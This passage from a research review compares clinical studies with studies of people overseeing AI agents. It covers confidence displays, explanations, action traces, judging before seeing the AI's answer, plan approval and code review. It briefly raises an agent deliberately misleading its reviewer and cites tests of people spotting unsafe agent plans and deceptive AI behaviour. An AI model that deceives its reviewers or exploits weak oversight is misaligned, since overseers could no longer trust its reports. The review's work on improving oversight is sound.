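Newer models have replaced all three, so the size of these gaps is out of date. The study is still useful because it separates calibration from discrimination. Telling the second agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates and brought them closer to the truth, but for GPT-5.2-Codex they fell about equally for good and bad code. A simple statistical correction worked better, cutting the calibration error to 0.01. But such a correction doesn't change how the estimates rank the code, and the AUROC was only 0.58, so a reviewer would see well-calibrated percentages and still have little idea which code to check.

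Li and colleagues found much better discrimination in web research, where confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 across five models. Discrimination was weaker earlier in the tasks. No measure of uncertainty had an AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. One possible reason for the better last-step result is that a research agent can look for a page that confirms its answer, whereas Kaddour and colleagues did not let the second agent run tests.

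The confidence figure is most informative once the work is finished, so it suits asynchronous oversight better than live supervision. Someone who watches the agent and waits for a low figure before stepping in would often interrupt runs that were about to succeed and miss others that were about to fail. The final figure also comes too late for actions that can't wait until the end, such as a payment halfway through the task.

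Training can improve an agent's calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating, at each step, a confidence that matched the outcome of the task. On simulated household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned which tasks it was likely to fail, and it remained weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Reviewers need the second ability more, because they are judging a particular attempt.

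Software can also estimate confidence from the record of an agent's run, without asking the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a simple model that does this using patterns across all the agent's steps. The model outperformed other methods on eight benchmarks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether people judge an agent better when they see its measured reliability than when they see its own confidence. It also calls for user studies on whether numbers, bands or clarifying questions from the agent lead people to rely on it appropriately.

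### Confidence in a step, a result or a permission

Suppose the agent repairing the billing program asks to run the command that refunds the overcharged customers. It might be 99% confident that the command will run properly and 80% confident that its list includes everyone who is owed money. If the screen shows only "99% confident", the reviewer may think the refunds are right. The figure has to be labeled with the claim it refers to, and the less certain claim should be more prominent.

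She can't tell from either figure whether the agent may issue refunds at all. This question rarely arises with clinical displays because the clinician, not the model, orders the treatment. An agent's permission often depends on a rule, such as the $500 limit on refunds, and checking a rule like that doesn't require a percentage. If the owner wrote only "sort out the overcharges", the agent has to interpret that instruction, and the reviewer needs to see the sentence it relied on. A safety reviewer would care most about permission, and couldn't trust the agent's stated confidence without checking it if the agent might be misleading her on purpose.

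Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a trace display that was close to a confidence display for results. It listed the task's requirements and put a green tick beside each one that the system judged the agent to have met. Some ticks were wrong, and the researchers suspect that these contributed to users' misplaced confidence. A tick can't show that the system was only 70% sure. The study did not test percentages or bands, so it doesn't show whether a less definite mark would have led users to go back and check the evidence.

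### A test with known errors

One experiment could settle much of this by testing the same display on clinicians checking AI-drafted notes and on reviewers checking AI agents' finished tasks. The researchers would plant known errors in half the notes and half the tasks. In both groups, some people would see no confidence figures, some the AI's real figures, and some the same figures shuffled at random between cases. If the real figures improved decisions more than the shuffled ones, reviewers would be using the information. If both increased rejections by the same amount, the display would only be making people more cautious, which the pharmacist trial could not rule out.

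The AI's confidence would have to separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both settings. Otherwise, clinicians might appear to benefit more simply because their model's confidence figures were better. The researchers would also need to include far more errors than earlier trials did. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the pharmacist trial's, from 77% to 83% of wrong approvals caught, they would need roughly 560 decisions about such errors under each version of the display, whereas Lester and colleagues had 30.

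## Whether explanations and action logs help reviewers find errors

A low confidence score can direct a reviewer to a doubtful answer, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the answer is wrong. Clinical interfaces show explanations to help with this, and AI agents produce a log of their actions. In most experiments, explanations changed how readily people accepted the AI's output, but far fewer experiments found that people noticed more of its mistakes.

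### What a reviewer can check with each

A clinical explanation, such as a feature attribution, a highlighted region of a scan, a similar past case or a published study, concerns one answer about one patient. An agent's trace records a series of steps. For the aquarium passes, these run from opening the aquarium's website to subtracting the price of the passes from the price of the tickets. The error may be in any of the steps, but every step can look fine if the error is something the agent never did, such as asking whether the family qualified for the residents' price.

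*Interpretability of Clinical Decision Support Systems Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes models that clinicians can inspect directly from "black box" models, which need a separate method to explain them afterwards. A decision tree, for example, shows the steps that produced its answer. An AI agent's trace is only partly like this, because it records the agent's actions and their results, but the reasons it includes are only the agent's own account.

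*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) distinguishes a language model's stated reasoning from an explanation produced after a clinical AI gives its advice, but draws a parallel between how people respond to the two. Almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad.

### Clinicians with a biased model

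The best-known clinical test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray, and 231 saw predictions alone.

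With a normal model and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their accuracy without AI. Predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations did not reduce this harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023). According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they could have revealed the bias, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

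The type of explanation can also matter. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's. When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown a typical X-ray. When it was wrong, accuracy was only 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with a typical X-ray, and the difference was not significant. Physicians shown boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly whether it was right or wrong, so the boxes, though quick to check, seem to have worked mainly by speeding up agreement.

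### Newer clinical experiments

Several later results suggest that explanations add little benefit beyond that of the prediction itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction was added. The last gain was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from expert dermatologists and also found no benefit from explanations beyond that of the advice.

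*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, is the main exception. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases in their own words, using a short description and at least one scan for each case. One group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

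| Advice | How often the AI was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points, not significant |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the AI's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, adds that the steps make the AI's assumptions visible, whereas short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade report, notes that the list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to considering several diagnoses in this way.

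But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its diagnoses, and it got one more of the 20 cases right than when it gave only a diagnosis. A radiologist who followed all the advice would score five percentage points higher because of that case. The gap between the two groups was 7.2 points, so better advice could account for much of it. The gap was also no longer statistically significant at the 5% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. A cleaner test would give all the radiologists the same diagnoses and show only half of them the reasoning.

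AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on chest imaging research published in August 2026. When the AI's written reasons were of higher quality, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions but also accepted more incorrect ones. Expertise gave readers some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a similar pattern in dermatology, where explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, so they were probably better able than many agent users to use the AI's reasoning critically.

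Even an accurate explanation can mislead. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations in medical imaging, found that correct explanations led users to agree with the AI when its answer was wrong. For example, an AI might correctly describe fluid around a patient's lungs but name the wrong cause. A physician who confirms the description may then trust the diagnosis too.

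Different explanations also expose different errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists reviewed an AI's assessment of how far a cancer had spread. One explanation let them check individual lesions for errors but not evaluate the AI's overall logic. A more abstract one exposed errors in that logic, but they found it hard to interpret. They most trusted the explanation that resembled their own clinical reasoning. These findings come from interviews, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured only a slight link between clinicians' trust and how far the AI's reasons overlapped with theirs (a correlation of 0.087). Still, reviewers may trust an agent's trace too much because its reasoning looks familiar, since an agent's steps are often the ones a person would have taken.

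### Evidence without a verdict

An interface can show what an AI found without showing its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people recruited online, who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Nine groups saw different parts of this work and a tenth saw none. The groups averaged about 72 people.

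The main comparison used 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them. People who saw just the search results and quotations did better than unassisted people when the assistant's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and about as well when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%, not a significant difference). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On-screen warnings that the assistant could be wrong didn't prevent the losses.

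Jain and colleagues also showed people two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". People didn't rely on these too much, but they didn't benefit from them either. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and many people may have ignored it.

The result for evidence alone is encouraging for agent design, with two reservations. The assistant's quotations may have been sound even where its verdict was wrong, so people were not necessarily resisting bad evidence. The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, the same pool of people's unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences. A display that helps new reviewers could hinder experienced ones, so a company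 would have to keep testing it.

Follow-up experiments by overlapping teams found the same weakness when people saw an AI's answers and explanations. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, each with a brief explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% overall. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, which was not significant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after they read the explanation.

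*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is closer to agent oversight. Some of its 3,957 items involved recognising unsafe plans by an AI agent. In one condition, assistance consisted of up to three candidate answers with reasons, shown in random order and without the AI's confidence. When the AI was wrong, the most common answer among three people was right 36.7% of the time without this assistance and 20.6% with it. Assistance also made people more likely to approve plans, so accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on detailed unsafe plans and rose on safe ones.

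Listing alternative answers didn't solve the problem. On questions about deceptive AI behaviour where the AI's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the people who picked a listed answer picked the right one. Shi and colleagues treat their comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. But the direction matches the clinical results, in which people also corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes after reading its arguments for them.

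### What people missed in Magentic-UI's trace

The most direct evidence on traces comes from three studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran with Magentic-UI, a research agent that works in a web browser. Each study had twelve participants. All worked at a large technology company, and most had used agents before.

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, collecting recipes for tuna appetizers, and calculating the savings on aquarium passes. Participants could read the full trace and step in. Even so, the person and the agent together got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

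Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked it only when the final answer seemed odd. Only three noticed that the agent had estimated the youth ticket price, and none of them reached the right answer. Only two discovered that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

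### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three formats for summarising a trace and filled them in by hand for finished tasks. Participants saw the agent's answer beside one of these summaries and had to decide whether the answer was correct. They could also open annotated screenshots and the full trace.

| Design | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
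|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions as boxes joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | Requirements the answer must meet, and assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Results were best with the specification, but this is weak evidence that it is the better design. Each design was tested on a different set of three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The rates for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. People also spent about a third longer with the specification and opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. This extra checking may explain some of the specification's advantage.

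When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

A flowchart of the aquarium task would invite the same mistake, because the agent's steps are much like those a careful person would take. It opens the website, finds the prices of a pass and a ticket, multiplies the ticket price by four visits and subtracts. But the website shows the residents' price only to visitors who tick a box, and the agent did not tick it. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent assumed that the family lived in Washington. Its assumption about residency depended on the page's layout, which a flowchart of its steps would not show.

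A specification can state the assumption on a separate line, such as "the family lives outside Washington State". The parents have information the agent lacked, so they know at once whether this is true, without finding the right screenshot or repeating the calculation. A list of requirements also gives them something to compare with the work. If one requirement is "uses the current youth price" and the agent never found that price, the parents can see the gap even though no action in the trace corresponds to it.

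Some participants felt lost because the specification did not show the order of events, and one called the context "very torn apart". When asked which display would best help them verify an answer, participants ranked the original full trace highest on average, although they liked using it least.

### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

The final interface therefore showed the specification and the trace on one screen and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking a requirement or assumption highlighted the relevant passage in the trace and the matching part of a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The researchers again wrote the lists by hand, based on the agent's account, so any requirement that the trace wrongly reported as met was also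 marked as met in the interface.

They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with ordinary trace) / standard deviation

People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Multiplying by J, a small-sample correction slightly below 1, gives an effect size of −0.65, where the minus sign means less time with the new interface. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

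| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because there were so few people. The interval for time includes zero, so the results are compatible with no time saved, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

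The published averages also imply that, with each display, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers they judged. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which people had rejected with the ordinary trace. The new interface may have helped people decide sooner, but they found no more errors with it in this sample.

The change in confidence is more troubling. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer reported an average confidence of 5.0 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong, so a company could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped distinguish missed errors from correct answers.

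Participants tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere. They could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in accuracy between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, so they might catch fewer errors with either display outside the laboratory.

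### Should the trace be hidden?

The clinical pattern Hiding Explanations by Default relies on users to look more closely when they disagree with the AI. Several Magentic-UI users already opened the trace only when an answer surprised them, so they missed errors whenever a wrong answer looked plausible. For example, most families don't know how much an annual pass should save them, so a figure that is off by $40 would not surprise them.

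People missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace in full view, so leaving everything open does not solve the problem either. The interface should keep the assumptions and any unmet requirements visible, like the skipped checks in the refund example, and collapse the individual steps beneath them. The steps should still be easy to reach, since every participant used the trace when it shared a screen with the specification, compared with half of those in the second study.

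Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the agent's argument for its answer is the safest part to hide. For example, the screen would show the price the agent found and the page it came from, but reviewers would click a button to see why the agent thinks the total is correct. This is an inference from a study of fact-checking, and Jain and colleagues removed the reasoning instead of hiding it. None of the Magentic-UI studies compared a collapsed trace with an open one.

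### Linking claims to their sources

This evidence also bears on another clinical pattern, Input-Explanation Visual Linking, which connects each part of an explanation to the data behind it. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked this linking, especially the links to the original websites. One participant who had struggled to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot found the highlighting particularly useful. Participants in Jain and colleagues' experiment also had links, along with quotations that the software ensured were word for word from the page.

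Links can still create false assurance. Some Magentic-UI users accepted wrong answers because there was evidence beside the answers, and they didn't always look at every screenshot when several supported one claim. The finding in *Fool Me Once?* also applies here. A link can take the parents to a genuine ticket price on the aquarium's website that is still the wrong price for their family.

Where the reviewer can open it, designers should link an agent's claim to the website, file or account that the agent was supposed to change, rather than to the agent's log. In the pizza order that went wrong, the participant believed a log that listed three items added to the cart, when the cart contained only two. A link to the cart would have exposed the mistake.

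Links also lead only to sources the agent used. One participant complained that citations force people to follow the agent's path when there may be better sources elsewhere. A screen can partly make up for this by listing what the agent looked for and didn't find. The participant with the clearest view on this ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two designs seemed to express confidence whether or not there was any.

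In the Magentic-UI studies, the researchers wrote these lists of assumptions and had as much time as they needed. In a product, the agent or a second model would have to write them, and it would have to detect, for example, that leaving a box unticked was an assumption about where the family lives. Two participants worried that a short list meant some assumptions were missing. Before testing such a display on reviewers, a developer could run the agent on tasks with known hidden assumptions and count how many appear on the list.

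## Whether reviewers should judge before they see the AI's answer

In the later Magentic-UI studies, people saw the agent's answer first and then looked for reasons to accept or reject it. The clinical pattern Delayed Prediction reverses that order. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a system detects lesions in patients' eyes but shows its results only after the ophthalmologist has submitted her own assessment. She would have examined the eye anyway, so the pattern adds little work. A person reviewing an agent's work has usually done none of it, so they would need something else to judge before seeing the answer.

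### Anchoring and the second look

Anchoring is the tendency to keep one's judgment close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who reads "probably malignant" before opening a scan may search mainly for signs of cancer and count an ambiguous shadow as one. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Sánchez warns against applying these numbers directly to practice because the experiment didn't involve a real AI product.

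With Delayed Prediction, the AI has not influenced the reviewer's first answer, so a disagreement is a useful sign that one of them is wrong and that she should look again.

When a physician answers before seeing the AI's answer, how she then handles disagreements matters as much as her first judgment. Suppose she answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the AI answers 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 questions, with the AI wrong on 8 and the physician wrong on 18. If she always keeps her own answer, she gets 80 right and gains nothing from the AI. If she looks into every disagreement and settles it correctly, she gets about 98 right.

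Both steps take time, which is why urgent warnings, such as sepsis alerts, are an exception to the pattern.

### Experiments with meals and dog X-rays

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before they accept an easy answer. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses to rule out another diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. In one version, participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

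When the AI was wrong, people using one of these versions picked the right ingredient to remove 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. People with no AI were right 49% of the time, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all the meals, the steps made no significant difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), probably because people also rejected some good suggestions.

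The three versions did about equally well, so the benefit may have come from any pause for thought, not specifically from committing to an answer. People also tended to do better on cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system less, so a company that chooses its screens by user ratings may end up with one that makes reviewers worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with each image, and the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them.

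The screen flagged a finding if the AI's confidence was at least 60%, so Fogliato and colleagues could compare findings just above and just below that threshold. The AI's confidence was almost the same for both groups, but only the findings above the threshold were flagged. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. Those who judged first reported 40% and 25%, so the gap was about half as large. For findings that needed immediate care, the order made almost no difference, perhaps because radiologists looked for these carefully anyway.

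On findings that radiologists usually agree about, reviewers who judged before seeing the AI's answer were more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups (90% and 91%), while the AI alone reached 94%. The groups were too small to establish whether differences of this size were real.

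The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's answer, or about 5% of those where the AI's answer differed from theirs. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't slow them down. Their median time per image was 139 seconds, compared with 152 for the other group.

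Radiologists can undervalue AI even when they don't have to judge before seeing its answer. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Delayed Prediction could make this worse by giving them an answer of their own to defend.

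### Physicians and language models

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active second look. Seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases and proposed next steps with the help of a customised version of GPT-4. The model analysed the case, compared its analysis with the physician's, and criticised each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before they wrote their own, and the other 43 wrote theirs first, using ordinary reference sources.

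In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who judged first averaged 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it from the start averaged 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. However, the physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first added 57 seconds to cases that took more than ten minutes, which was not significant. Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds, which was significant.

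These results do not support Delayed Prediction, but the trial did not test how well physicians catch errors. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, which was on average better than the physicians' own answers, and anchoring on good advice does little harm.

In the same trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI had instructions to ignore those answers in its own analysis. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for a second opinion. To prevent this, a designer can have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, but show the analysis only after the physician has answered.

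*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. All could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

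*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The physicians could choose when to look, much like the people who had to click for a suggestion in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Neither this choice nor the training protected them from the errors. The trial did not require anyone to record a diagnosis before looking.

Inexperienced physicians may be the hardest to design for. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and much of the benefit disappeared when the list was biased. Having less experienced physicians judge before they see the AI's answer (Delayed Prediction) may well protect them from bad advice, but their first answers are the most likely to need changing.

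Another approach is to keep the order the same and warn physicians about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial had no group that judged before seeing the AI's answer, so it can't show which method works better. But this kind of warning has an advantage for agent oversight, because reviewers can benefit from it without doing any of the agent's work.

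### What an agent's reviewer could decide first

The administrator can decide on a refund before she sees the agent's proposal because the decision is small. But a programmer who wrote her own repair to the billing program before looking at the agent's would have no reason to use an agent. To follow Mitchell and colleagues' advice and record a decision first, the reviewer of a long task needs to commit to something smaller than a full solution. The table lists four possibilities.

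| First commitment | Example for the billing repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements written before the agent starts | "Refunded charges must not count towards the total" | She may leave out the one that matters |
| A prediction of the result | "About 40 customers are owed money" | It exposes only large errors |
| Approval of the agent's plan | Find the duplicate tax, remove it, test the program, send refunds | She sees the agent's ideas before forming her own |
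| A test with a known answer | A $50 charge followed by a $50 refund must leave a balance of zero | She has to think of what could go wrong |

A prediction takes the least effort of these. The family considering aquarium passes could write down roughly how much they expect to save, then look again if the agent's answer is three times as large. They should not show the agent their figure, because it might influence the answer, as the physicians' diagnoses influenced the AI's answers in Everett and colleagues' trial.

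*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check independently. Reviewers of long agent tasks may therefore most need to form a judgment before they see the AI's answer, but they may also find it hardest to do so.

### Approving a plan

Many agents show a plan before they start work, and approving it can feel like deciding in advance. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this kind of agent with 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and arranging a television repair. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, and worked in a simulation. Some participants could edit its plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and others could not. In each group, some participants approved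 or corrected every action as the agent worked, and the rest let it run.

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one:

calibrated trust = 1 if (trusts the plan and the plan is correct) or (distrusts the plan and the plan is flawed), and 0 otherwise

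The study used the same kind of measure for the finished work. Involvement helped people fix flawed plans and execution mistakes, and the agent then performed better. But it did not make their trust in the plan or the result better calibrated. It also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

He et al. suspect that plausible plans misled people. Some flaws would be hard to notice on a first reading. The agent turned each main step of a plan into a single action, so if a step described two actions, the agent could skip one. For example, "check the card's debt and pay it" sounds sensible, but the agent might only check the debt.

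An approved plan is also a poor substitute for an independent judgment. Participants in the study by He and colleagues saw the agent's plan before they had made one of their own, which is the order Delayed Prediction is supposed to avoid. To follow the pattern, a reviewer would list the main steps or risks herself before opening the agent's plan. The study did not test that version.

### Programmers and silent defects

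*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what reviewers do with an agent's finished work. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom admitted to approving work they hadn't properly examined. They then watched 36 people who knew Python each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent.

For each task, participants read a brief that listed every requirement and asked the agent to write a function. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code also had to pass a set of automatic checks, whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Each participant had two tasks of each kind:

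- *No defect*: the agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- *Silent defect*: the code broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks.
- *Visible failure*: the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three and saw their results after the first round. One silent-defect task had no usable result. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the remaining 71 (39%).

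One task was to add up a member's charges, taking account of refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the brief or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to trace how far each review got.

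| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.

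Nearly everyone checked something, so people approving code unread doesn't fully explain the low success rate. They failed most often at choosing what to check. In 23 tasks they did only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. When they examined a risk specific to the task, they usually produced evidence of the defect, although in five cases they didn't understand the evidence on their screen.

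This is the best available support for having reviewers design their own tests. Participants fixed 26 of the 40 defects where they examined a task-specific risk, and two of the other 31. But nobody assigned them to test or not to test, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Better programmers may have written better tests. Participants who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Success rates also varied widely by task, from 8% on one to 75% on the charges task.

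The study is less encouraging about written requirements. Every participant had a complete list and could reopen it at any time, yet they missed 43 of the 71 defects. Participants might have remembered the requirements better if they had written them themselves, but someone would still have to turn each one into a check. One participant did this after noticing that the example in the brief didn't cover a requirement to ignore capital letters, and the code failed the test.

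Some participants asked the agent to write the tests as well as the code. This can work, but the reviewer needs to understand what the tests cover, because an agent that overlooked refunds in the code may overlook them in the tests too.

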